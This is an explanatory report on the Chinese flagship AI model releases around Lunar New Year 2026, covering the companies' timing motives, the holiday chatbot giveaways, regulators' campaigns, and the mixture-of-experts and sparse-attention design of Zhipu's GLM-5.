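# The Chinese AI model releases around Lunar New Year 2026

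## What was released, by whom and when

Between 27 January and 16 February 2026, five Chinese companies released new flagship AI models, meaning their most capable general models at the time. The companies were Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba. The public break for Lunar New Year (also called Spring Festival), China's main holiday, began on 15 February, and New Year's Day was 17 February. ByteDance also released a video generator, Seedance 2.0, which went viral on Chinese social media. DeepSeek, whose next model many people in the industry were waiting for, released no flagship in these weeks.

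### January 2025

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025, shortly before that year's Spring Festival. R1 is a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's free chat app, which ran on its general model V3, then overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. According to The Jakarta Post's *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for agent era* (2026), investors and Silicon Valley were shocked that a Chinese firm had matched OpenAI's best model, seemingly at a fraction of the cost.

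DeepSeek's rise also surprised its much larger Chinese rivals, ByteDance and Alibaba. Alibaba responded first, with Qwen 2.5-Max. By February 2026, the technology site The Information was reporting that DeepSeek would soon launch a successor, V4. A Reuters roundup in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described rivals hurrying to release their own models to avoid being surprised again.

### Some terms

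A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It limits how long a document the model can read and how much of its own earlier work it can use. GLM-5's window of 200,000 tokens can hold a long novel.

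Training a model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. Some companies release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model. News reports often call such models "open-source", which slightly overstates how open they are. The company usually keeps the training data private, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. With a closed model, the company also keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or a paid connection to their own software (an API).

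Nearly every company in this round advertised its model as an agent. An agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, rather than just replying to a message as a chatbot does. For example, it might open files, run a program, read the error message, change the code and run the program again.

To make a model good at this, companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes a typical case. The company takes a real bug from a public code repository and has the model try to fix it in an isolated copy of the software. It then runs tests that failed before the fix, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still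 pass if the fix hasn't broken anything else.

### The releases in order

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, was the first to release a model, Kimi K2.5. The company's product page, *Kimi K2.5*, dates the release to 27 January, and Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026) also reports that the company announced it that Tuesday. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) gives 26 January, which may be the American date, since Monday evening in the United States is Tuesday morning in Beijing. K2.5 accepts images and video as well as text. It can turn a picture of a web page into working code and divide a large job among up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel.

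The press expected at least two more flagship models before the holiday. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, citing the South China Morning Post, named them as Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.2. Both companies had gone public in Hong Kong in January, with Zhipu raising $558 million and MiniMax $620 million.

Zhipu, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, let the public use GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha before it announced the model. Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February, with no stated maker, on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can try models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) gives that date, but CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language channel, gives 8 February. The model was free, and according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) it processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first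 day. OpenRouter warned users that the unnamed provider logged every prompt and answer and might use them to improve the model.

Developers liked Pony Alpha's coding and argued about who had made the model. OpenRouter had hosted anonymous trials before, including one of Quasar Alpha, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives a preliminary count of the guesses about Pony Alpha. A quarter of users guessed Claude Sonnet 5, a model they expected from the American company Anthropic. Another 20% guessed DeepSeek, and 10% guessed Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's xAI. The rest guessed GLM-5.

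Zhipu's own figures make it hard to fully accept its claim that the trial was free of prejudice about Chinese models and drew "pure and unbiased" feedback. The correct guesses, which Zhipu gives only as "the rest", come to 45%, more than any other answer. Developers also had plenty of clues. The model called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts, Zhipu had already announced a release around Spring Festival, and 2026 is the Year of the Horse. The figures do support the idea that many developers found the model strong enough to be Anthropic's next one. They were also judging what OpenRouter labels an early testing version, which may not have behaved exactly like the finished GLM-5.

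Reuters dates the announcement to Wednesday 11 February and CGTN to late that day, while Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) gives Thursday 12 February. Zhipu's own release log, *New Released*, confirms 12 February. The dates probably differ because the model came out around midnight in Beijing. It was then the morning of 11 February in California, sixteen hours behind, and the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about the model in *GLM-5* on that date. Zhipu built the model for long programming jobs and published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions.

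MiniMax, a Shanghai company with a video generator (Hailuo AI) and an app for talking to AI characters (Talkie), released M2.5 at almost the same time. Earlier reports had called the model M2.2. Reuters reported that it was running on MiniMax's overseas agent website on Wednesday 11 February, and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks* dates the general release to the 12th. MiniMax's announcement described M2.5 as a model for coding, web search and office work that was cheap enough for customers to leave running. M2.5 was the company's third model in three and a half months.

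On the same Thursday, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video with sound. Users can guide it with text, images, audio clips and other videos. ByteDance also makes Doubao, China's most popular AI chatbot. *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance's announcement, is dated 12 February and describes the model as "recently launched". Some users had access a little earlier. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation in Beijing, described a recently tested tool that had already set off a craze for making short videos.

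ByteDance's flagship language model followed two days later, on 14 February. The company's research group calls it Seed 2.0, while customers know it as Doubao 2.0. ByteDance's *Seed Research* page gives the 14 February date. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives 13 February, possibly again because of a time difference, although it dates GLM-5 by the Beijing calendar. Doubao 2.0 consists of three general models of different sizes and one programming model. *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) explains that customers can use the largest general model and the programming model in the Doubao app and in TRAE, ByteDance's program for writing code, and can connect their own software to all four models.

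Alibaba, the e-commerce group, made the last release, Qwen3.5, on Lunar New Year's Eve, 16 February. It had released another large model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, only weeks earlier. Like K2.5, Qwen3.5 handles images as well as text.

Several other releases were smaller or more specialised. Tencent released HY-1.8B-2Bit, a model compressed to fit on a phone, and iFlytek released Spark X2, which it trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. NetEase Youdao released LobsterAI, an assistant that works on the user's own computer. Ant Group released Ling-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters, and Kuaishou released Kling 3.0, a video generator.

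In the week before the holiday, DeepSeek quietly enlarged its chatbot's context window from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, which users took as a sign that it was testing V4 on them. On 18 February ChinaTalk still had no official news of V4 to report. DeepSeek released V4 in April. By then MiniMax had already replaced M2.5 with M2.7, on 18 March. Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

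### Size and running cost

The four models with open weights all use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary ("dense") network, every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses a selector to pick a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), K2.5 has 384 experts and uses 8 for each token. A model's total parameters are all the parameters it contains. Its active parameters are those used for a given token, which include the chosen experts and the parts of the network that every token passes through.

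The table's figures for K2.5, GLM-5 and M2.5 come from their makers' technical reports, though MiniMax's figures are for M2, the first model in the same series as M2.5. The figures for Qwen3.5 come from *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), published in the newsletter Recode China AI. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that ByteDance has not disclosed the size of Seedance 2.0. The company also published no parameter counts for Doubao 2.0.

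| Model | Maker | Date (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Weights | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | about 3% | Open | Coding from text and images; parallel agents |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 12 February | 744 billion | 40 billion | about 5% | Open | Long programming tasks |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February | 230 billion | 10 billion | about 4% | Open | Low-cost coding and office work |
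| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 12 February | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | Closed | Video with sound |
| Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | 14 February | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | Closed | Chatbot, agents and coding |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 16 February | 397 billion | 17 billion | about 4% | Open | General work with text and images; agents |

The active share matters because active parameters account for most of the computing. As a rule of thumb, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. GLM-5 therefore needs roughly 80 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need about 1.5 trillion. This estimate excludes the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The saving is small for a chatbot's short answer but substantial for an agent, which may process millions of tokens.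 MiniMax reports that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on a standard set of software bugs.

A model that uses a small share of its parameters for each token can still need a lot of compute. K2.5 has the smallest active share of the four, at 3%, but does more than three times as much arithmetic per token as M2.5 because it has a trillion parameters in total. Qwen3.5 has almost the same active share as M2.5 but does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token.

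The design does not save memory, because the selector may choose any expert for the next token and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. According to Willison, GLM-5's files total 1.51 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can spread the cost of that hardware among them. Someone who downloads the weights for private use needs the same amount of memory for just one user, so most people will still pay somebody else to run a model of GLM-5's size.

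## Why companies and regulators act just before the holiday

China's Lunar New Year holiday in 2026 lasted nine days, from 15 to 23 February. Journalists and analysts give four reasons why companies released models just before it: staff were about to go on holiday, people would have time at home to try new apps, DeepSeek might release first, and newly listed companies wanted news for their investors. The evidence for these reasons is mostly circumstantial. The evidence that companies planned their holiday cash giveaways is much stronger. These giveaways promoted chatbot apps and mostly did not depend on the new models.

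### Four explanations for the release dates

ChinaTalk writes that Chinese technology companies treat the holiday "like a product-launch deadline" because everyone then leaves for the break. This is plausible, since engineers must be on hand after a release to fix faults and add servers. But the dates fit only loosely, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and Ant Group released Ling-2.5-1T on 16 February, the second day of the public break.

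A holiday deadline should also produce a rush every year, but according to Recode China AI, these weeks used to be a quiet time when companies reviewed the past year and let employees rest. They were already busier in 2025. On 28 January, the first day of that year's break, Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, reported a flurry of Chinese launches alongside DeepSeek's.

News coverage around the National Day holiday, another long public break in early October, gives some support to the idea that the industry slows down when staff are away. A weekly digest of Chinese AI news tracked 132 stories in the holiday week (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*), compared with 297 in a September week (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). Some of that drop must come from journalists taking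 the same week off.

The second explanation is that companies want to reach the large holiday audience. A Reuters story in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, described ByteDance as one of several firms hoping for attention while hundreds of millions of people gathered with their families. Asia Society, an American institution that studies Asia, calls the holiday a rare chance for Chinese AI companies to "force scale adoption". This explanation fits ByteDance and Alibaba, which have chatbot apps for the general public, better than Zhipu and MiniMax, which were selling GLM-5 and M2.5 mainly for programming and office work just as their Chinese customers were stopping work for the holiday.

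Companies also didn't need a new flagship model to reach people on holiday. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan to promote its chatbot, although the only Tencent model in Reuters' list of pre-holiday releases was a small one for phones. Alibaba began its giveaway ten days before it released Qwen3.5, while its app still ran on the older Qwen3.

Rivalry explains the start-ups' behaviour better. Recode China AI argues that rumours about DeepSeek's V4 meant other companies could not wait, because a new model stays competitive for a few months at most. If V4 had come out first and been much better, a rival's finished model would have looked outdated on release. Releasing early at least gave the rival a few days or weeks of attention. Recode China AI also thinks MiniMax probably timed M2.5 to respond to the other new models, and possibly to V4.

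On 29 January, Osawa and Liu reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba to Launch New Models in Race for AI Supremacy* that both companies planned launches around the holiday. In early February, according to a Reuters article in TechCentral, Alibaba's developers submitted software support for "upcoming Qwen 3.5 series models" to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. These plans are good evidence that the two companies chose the date in advance, but they don't show why. The press expected DeepSeek's V4 in the same weeks, so a company racing DeepSeek would have picked the same date as one aiming for the holiday.

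The investor explanation applies most directly to Zhipu and MiniMax, which had listed in Hong Kong in January. Zhipu had said it would spend the proceeds on its next generation of models, according to Euronews (2026), and GLM-5 was the first result for its new shareholders. The day after that release, a filing showed that Zhipu was planning a second listing, in Shanghai. TechCentral's article contrasts this with DeepSeek, whose parent is a hedge fund controlled by its founder and which has no outside investors to please. DeepSeek was also the company that did not release a flagship model for the holiday, which fits the explanation but is only one case. Moonshot, which had no listed shares, released its model first, though it too was reportedly trying to raise money.

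### WeChat's red envelopes

Chinese families have long given each other money in red envelopes at Lunar New Year. *The red envelope war in 2018*, by two researchers at the Swiss business school IMD, describes how technology companies took up the custom. In 2014 Tencent added a digital red envelope to its messaging app WeChat, so that users could send money to friends and relatives. The following year it became the official distributor of red envelopes during the Spring Festival Gala, a New Year's Eve variety show on China Central Television (CCTV) with more than 700 million viewers.

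Millions of people linked their bank cards to WeChat as a result. The linked cards were worth far more to Tencent than the envelopes, because people could also use them to pay for taxis, bills and shopping. Alibaba already owned China's leading payment service, Alipay, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared Tencent's move to Pearl Harbor. In 2016 Alibaba paid $41 million to outbid Tencent for the Gala. WeChat users sent 47 billion envelopes in the six days around New Year 2017, by Tencent's count. By 2018 the two companies were expected to give away a total of $826 million in cash and coupons.

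In 2026, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, told internal meetings that he hoped the company's chatbot, Yuanbao, could repeat the success of 2015, according to Sun (2026) in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway*. This is the closest the evidence about the holiday comes to a company head stating a motive, and it concerns an app promotion. Alibaba also had a public aim of making its Qwen app part of people's everyday spending during the holiday, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year*.

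The comparison with WeChat is imperfect because people who try a chatbot for a free drink can easily go back to another one the next day. WeChat users had more reason to stay once they had linked a bank card, and the friends they wanted to pay were also on the app.

### The 2026 giveaways

Four large companies ran promotions. The table gives the sums they announced and what they offered.

| App | Owner | Start | Announced sum | What users did | What they could get |
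|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | Baidu | 26 January | 500 million yuan ($72 million) | Used Baidu's AI assistant | Cash |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 1 February | 1 billion yuan ($144 million) | Entered prize draws in the app | Up to 10,000 yuan |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 6 February | 3 billion yuan ($430 million) | Updated the app or invited a new user, then ordered through the chatbot | A 25-yuan voucher; cash prizes from 13 February |
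| Doubao | ByteDance | 16 February (main event) | – | Made greetings and pictures; entered a sweepstake | One of 100,000 gifts, or up to 8,888 yuan |

Alibaba's promotion was the largest of those with an announced sum, and it required the most from users. Anyone who updated the Qwen app or brought in a new user received a voucher worth a cup of milk tea at any of more than 300,000 shops, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Users then told the chatbot what they wanted. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) explains that Qwen suggested drinks from nearby shops, and users with an Alipay account could choose one and pay with a single tap without leaving the chat. Alipay supplied the location and delivery address. Alibaba wanted people to get used to letting a chatbot buy things for them.

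Users placed five million orders in the first five hours and more than ten million in the first nine. The app broke down under the load, and delivery drivers queued outside tea shops. Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Website Crashes* reports that users who persuaded three friends to download the app in one day entered a draw for 10,000 yuan, and that a second round, with cash prizes of up to 2,888 yuan, was due to start on 13 February.

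People would normally have passed such offers on through WeChat, but WeChat blocked the Qwen links under its rules against paying people to share. It applied the same rules to Baidu and even to its own parent company, Tencent. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) reports that WeChat stopped opening Yuanbao's red-envelope links on 4 February, the first day users could withdraw their winnings, so users had to copy the link into a browser. Tencent's envelopes had spread through WeChat in 2015, so Yuanbao lost much of the advantage that Pony Ma was hoping to use again.

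Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders between 6 and 11 February, according to the company article *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026). Wang calls this a "behavioral shift" towards shopping with AI, but that is hard to conclude from six days in which Alibaba was giving away tea. The campaign's 3 billion yuan would pay for exactly 120 million vouchers at 25 yuan each. This match may be a coincidence, because Alibaba spent part of the money on other rewards and some orders were probably not free. It still suggests that the order count mostly reflects how much Alibaba was prepared to pay.

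Nearly half the orders came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through the app. Tencent reported that 49% of the people in its red-envelope campaign lived in smaller cities and towns, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). The companies find these groups hardest to reach during the rest of the year, but at New Year younger relatives come home and can show them how an app works.

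The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the companies spent more than 8 billion yuan (over $1.1 billion) in total. The three announced sums add up to 4.5 billion yuan. The rest would include ByteDance's spending. Longport's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* explains that the bank also counted media exposure and the cost of directing users from the companies' other apps.

### ByteDance at the Spring Festival Gala

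ByteDance focused on the Gala, which had worked for Tencent in 2015. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, became the show's exclusive AI cloud partner, as EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* reports. ByteDance already knew how to handle the traffic because its video app Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had dealt with 70.3 billion red-envelope interactions during the 2021 show.

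CCTV broadcast the 2026 Gala on 16 February. The hosts repeatedly asked viewers to open the Doubao app and make a New Year greeting or a cartoon-style profile picture, according to KrASIA, a business news site. ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao that day, which produced more than 50 million profile pictures and over 100 million greetings. ByteDance's sweepstake prizes included humanoid robots, drones, electric cars and 3D printers, The Information reported.

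Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in the Gala's busiest minute, when a host announced a second round. According to EqualOcean, their ordinary use shortly before the Gala was 63 trillion tokens a day, or about 44 billion a minute, presumably mostly from businesses and ByteDance's own products. The peak was less than one and a half times an average minute if the Gala figure covers the same services, but if it covers only the app, those tokens were in addition to the usual load.

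ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 two days before the Gala and put its largest general model in the app. It knew the Gala's date well in advance and would have wanted its best model ready for a national television audience. This is the strongest case for a link between a flagship's release date and the holiday, but ByteDance did not give the holiday as a reason. The link is inferred from the sequence of events and the report of ByteDance's plans in January.

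### How many users stayed

Two research firms counted the apps' daily users and got very different figures. The table shows the figures from AICPB, which tracks Chinese chatbots, as Pan and Goh of Reuters reported them on 25 February.

| App | Early February | Peak, 16 February | 21 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 25 million | over 100 million | Below its peak |
| Yuanbao | 20 million | 50 million | Below its peak, after the steepest fall |
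| Qwen | under 10 million | 30 million | 22 million |

QuestMobile, the other firm, put Qwen at 73.5 million users on 7 February, more than twice AICPB's figure for Qwen's best day. It counted 78.7 million for Doubao on the same date and more than 144 million after the Gala promotion. The firms may be counting different things. Tencent said Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users, which matches AICPB's number, but there is no similar check for Qwen or Doubao. Both firms put Doubao ahead of Qwen and show very large jumps during the promotions.

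Qwen appears to have been the most successful app at keeping users, based on AICPB's figures. On 21 February, five days after its peak, it still had 22 million users, down from 30 million but more than double the number at the start of the month. But the holiday wasn't over, and Alibaba was still offering coupons. Longport's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), summarizing a Morgan Stanley report, notes that they ran until 3 March. The figure therefore can't show how many people would use Qwen without a discount.

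Analysts disagreed about Doubao too. Morgan Stanley concluded from QuestMobile's data that only Doubao and Qwen had kept their users, while AICPB expected both Doubao and Yuanbao to struggle to keep theirs. By the end of March, Michigan Public was citing Chinese reports that daily use had fallen back since the holiday. It also interviewed Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao. He ordered one free milk tea through Qwen and did not use Qwen again.

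### The market regulator's warning

On 13 February the State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven internet companies and told them to avoid cutthroat competition and aggressive promotions. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists the laws the regulator told them to obey, which cover unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and online trade. The regulator published its statement the next day.

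ChinaTalk treats the meeting as a response to the AI giveaways. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* says only that the meeting "may have been related" to them. Judging by the companies that attended, the meeting could have been about the AI giveaways or the expensive competition in food delivery. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin were there, and all four groups were running AI promotions. JD.com and Meituan, which had been competing in food delivery, also attended. The seventh company was Taobao Shangou, the quick-delivery service that Alibaba had connected to the Qwen app, which made the free tea part of both the AI promotions and the delivery competition.

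The warning was also part of a much longer campaign. China's leadership had called for an end to "excessive competition" in July 2024, and the regulator had summoned food-delivery companies in May and July 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Regulators called in platforms again after the holiday, according to Caixin Global reports from March and June 2026. The June meeting took place around "618", a large annual shopping festival. The February warning therefore most likely came when it did because companies were spending heavily on promotions, which they do at New Year and at other times.

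The regulator acted late if it wanted to stop the giveaways. On the day of the meeting, Tencent's campaign was almost two weeks old and Alibaba's second round was due to begin. Alibaba's coupons then continued for more than two weeks.

### The internet regulator's campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, announced a month-long clean-up on 12 February. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, lists targets including "junk information" mass-produced with AI and classic cartoons altered with AI to show violent or vulgar scenes. Much of the campaign was unrelated to AI. It also covered rumours about holiday travel, showing off wealth, and posts that might put people off marriage or having children.

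The regulator runs a campaign like this every year. The launch dates below come from Euronews (2022) for 2022, Digital Policy Alert for 2023 and its *Announced Qinglang 2024 Spring Festival Internet Environment Improvement Special Action* for 2024, and China Daily's *Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (2025) for 2025.

| Year | Campaign launched | New Year's Day | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
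| 2022 | 25 January | 1 February | 7 |
| 2023 | 18 January | 22 January | 4 |
| 2024 | 29 January | 10 February | 12 |
| 2025 | 19 January | 29 January | 10 |
| 2026 | 12 February | 17 February | 5 |

The timing is clearly deliberate, since the regulator names the campaign after the festival. ChinaTalk says that regulators have learned to issue rules and penalties "when attention is at its peak", but offers no evidence that publicity is the aim. In 2022, the regulator said it wanted a healthy and festive internet during the holiday, especially for children. The 2026 campaign's launch on the same day as GLM-5, M2.5 and Seedance 2.0 needs no special explanation. The 2025 campaign, announced the day before DeepSeek released R1, already covered fake images made with AI. By 2026, low-quality AI content had become common enough to be a target in its own right.

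Most of the penalties for unlabelled AI content must have come before the regulator announced its holiday campaign. Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated material. TechNode (2026) reported on 13 February that the regulator said it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures. The regulator had announced the campaign only one day earlier, which was hardly enough time for all this work. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, describes the penalties as the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labels became compulsory.

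The regulator may have published the total just before the holiday so that it would serve as a warning, but enforcement continued long afterwards and grew. By early May the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts for unlabelled AI content, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). A separate, broader action in March against AI-made junk, misinformation and illegal activity removed nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts, according to OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026). February's figures were small by comparison, and ChinaTalk had already called the 543,000 items a drop in the ocean for an internet of China's size.

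### Releases in other months

Some of the rush of Chinese models around Lunar New Year was the normal pace of the industry in early 2026. February was just as busy in the United States, where companies had no Lunar New Year deadline. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in what Recode China AI calls "the same compressed window".

On the available figures, February 2026 does not stand out for the number of Chinese models released, though months are hard to compare because nobody seems to have counted releases all year by the same criteria. The business newspaper Nikkei Asia counted 16 models in September 2026, according to *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Reuters' pre-holiday list and ChinaTalk's roundup together name about a dozen for the first half of February, if the four versions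 of Doubao 2.0 count as one. Nikkei Asia counted only leading companies, while the February dozen includes a robotics start-up and a video generator from Kuaishou. A stricter count would lower the February total, and counting each version of Doubao separately would raise it.

September is also an awkward comparison because the National Day holiday starts on 1 October, and companies might have been hurrying to finish before that break too. But DeepSeek, at least, released V4.1-Flash almost three weeks before the holiday, in the second week of September.

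Companies can end up releasing models together even without a holiday, as they did in July, when China has no long public holiday. Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). On 31 July, DeepSeek put a finished version of its V4-Flash model into public testing, MiniMax released a video model called H3, and ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, according to *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026).

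The companies' ordinary schedules also matter. Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025, GLM-5 52 days later and GLM-5.1 54 days after that. The two intervals were nearly equal, which suggests that Zhipu was keeping to its usual pace. A company that releases a model every 53 days has roughly a 40% chance of releasing one in any particular three weeks (21 ÷ 53), so Zhipu's release just before the holiday needs little explanation on its own.

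Releases by five companies in three weeks are harder to attribute to chance. If all five worked independently at Zhipu's pace, each would have a 40% chance of releasing a model in a given three-week period, and the chance that all five would do so is about 1% (0.4⁵). This somewhat overstates the coincidence, because people chose the three weeks after noticing the cluster. Even so, the companies were probably responding to something in common, perhaps the holiday, or to each other, as happened on 31 July. The holiday probably determined the week of release for ByteDance and Alibaba, which had planned around it and had apps to promote. For Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, the wish to get ahead of DeepSeek is at least as good an explanation.

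## GLM-5: how Zhipu built a model for long coding tasks

An agent repairing a large program may read dozens of files and run hundreds of commands before it finishes. Most of what it reads and writes stays in its context window, so the model has to work with very long texts. Each practice attempt during reinforcement learning can also take a long time. According to Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, much of what is new in the model is meant to handle long texts and long attempts more efficiently. The company calls its goal "agentic engineering", in which agents plan and write the code themselves. It contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a person prompts a model to write code.

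### Pre-training and longer contexts

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Zhipu used 27 trillion tokens for this and another 1.55 trillion for a second stage, mid-training, for a total of about 28.5 trillion. Its earlier model GLM-4.5 was trained on 23 trillion, according to Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5 has about twice as many total parameters as GLM-4.5's 355 billion, but only a quarter more active ones. Zhipu increased the number of experts from 160 to 256, but each token still passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens share.

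Much of the new data was code. Zhipu collected 28% more unique code tokens than before. For mid-training, it also assembled about 10 million pairs of reported problems and proposed code changes from public repositories, together with the relevant files. This put a fault, the surrounding program and the repair in a single text. Before further training, GLM-5's base model beat GLM-4.5's on both of Zhipu's coding tests but did worse on both mathematics tests. The extra code may have weakened the model's mathematics somewhat, leaving later training stages to make up the difference.

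Pre-training used texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Mid-training raised the limit to 32,000 tokens (for 1 trillion tokens of data), then 128,000 (500 billion) and finally 200,000 (50 billion). Zhipu used books, academic papers and records of agents at work. It also made artificial documents by interleaving similar texts, so that the model had to connect passages that were far apart. The 200,000-token stage also improved results on texts within the earlier 128,000-token limit.

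### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In every layer, an ordinary model compares the new token with all earlier tokens and gives more weight to those that seem relevant. The last token of a 128,000-token text takes about 128,000 comparisons per layer, and the whole text takes about 8 billion (half of 128,000 squared). Doubling the length of the text quadruples the total number of comparisons.

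GLM-5 reduces this work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Hugging Face's *GLM-5* takes Zhipu's choice as a strong sign that DeepSeek still leads in model architecture.

The method adds a small component, the indexer, to each layer. The indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score, and attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The score of an earlier token *s* for the current token *t* is:

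I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

GLM-5's indexer has 32 heads, numbered *j*, which can each measure a different kind of relevance. For each head, it turns the current token into a list of 128 numbers, q. It turns the earlier token into a single list of the same length, k, which all the heads share. Multiplying q and k entry by entry and adding up the products gives a large number when they match well. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The weights w, which depend on the current token, determine how much each head counts.

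With 128,000 tokens in the context, attention uses 2,048 of them, or 1.6%. With 200,000 it uses about 1%, and with fewer than 2,048 it uses them all. Zhipu reports that the method cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, much less than the factor of about 60 that the 1.6% might suggest at 128,000 tokens.

The main reason is that the indexer still has to score every earlier token. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) explains that the indexer needs more compute as the text grows, while the attention step's compute stays flat. Each score takes little compute because the indexer is small and uses low-precision arithmetic, but the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

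In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Zhipu measured how much time removing indexers saves in a smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters and the same kind of attention. With all its indexers, the model took 19.5 seconds to read a 200,000-token prompt. Removing half of them cut this to 13.7 seconds, and removing three quarters cut it to 10.7. Both results imply that the full set of indexers took nearly 12 seconds, or about 60% of the total. The same calculation for a 10,000-token prompt gives roughly 30%.

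The indexer may not explain the whole gap. Bai and colleagues say it needs about a tenth of the computation of the main attention. If scoring a token takes a tenth as much work as attending to it, the work at 128,000 tokens should fall to about 12% of the original (10% for the indexer and 1.6% for attention), an eightfold reduction. Zhipu does not show how it arrived at 1.5 to 2 times. Its figure may be an average over whole texts, in which the early tokens have few others to skip. The hardware probably also loses some time, because attention cannot start until the indexer has selected tokens, and chips are generally slower at fetching scattered data than one continuous block.

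Much of the indexers' work was unnecessary. Bai and colleagues found that neighbouring layers had 70% to 100% of their chosen tokens in common, so most layers could reuse another layer's selection. Keeping a quarter of GLM-5's indexers made it at least 1.3 times faster on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Its average score on long-text tests barely changed (78.4 to 78.0) when the researchers used a search to choose which indexers to keep, but fell to 72.7 when they kept every fourth one. Zhipu later built sharing into GLM-5.2, where each indexer serves four layers. According to the model's repository page, operations per token fell by a factor of 2.9 with a context of 1 million tokens.

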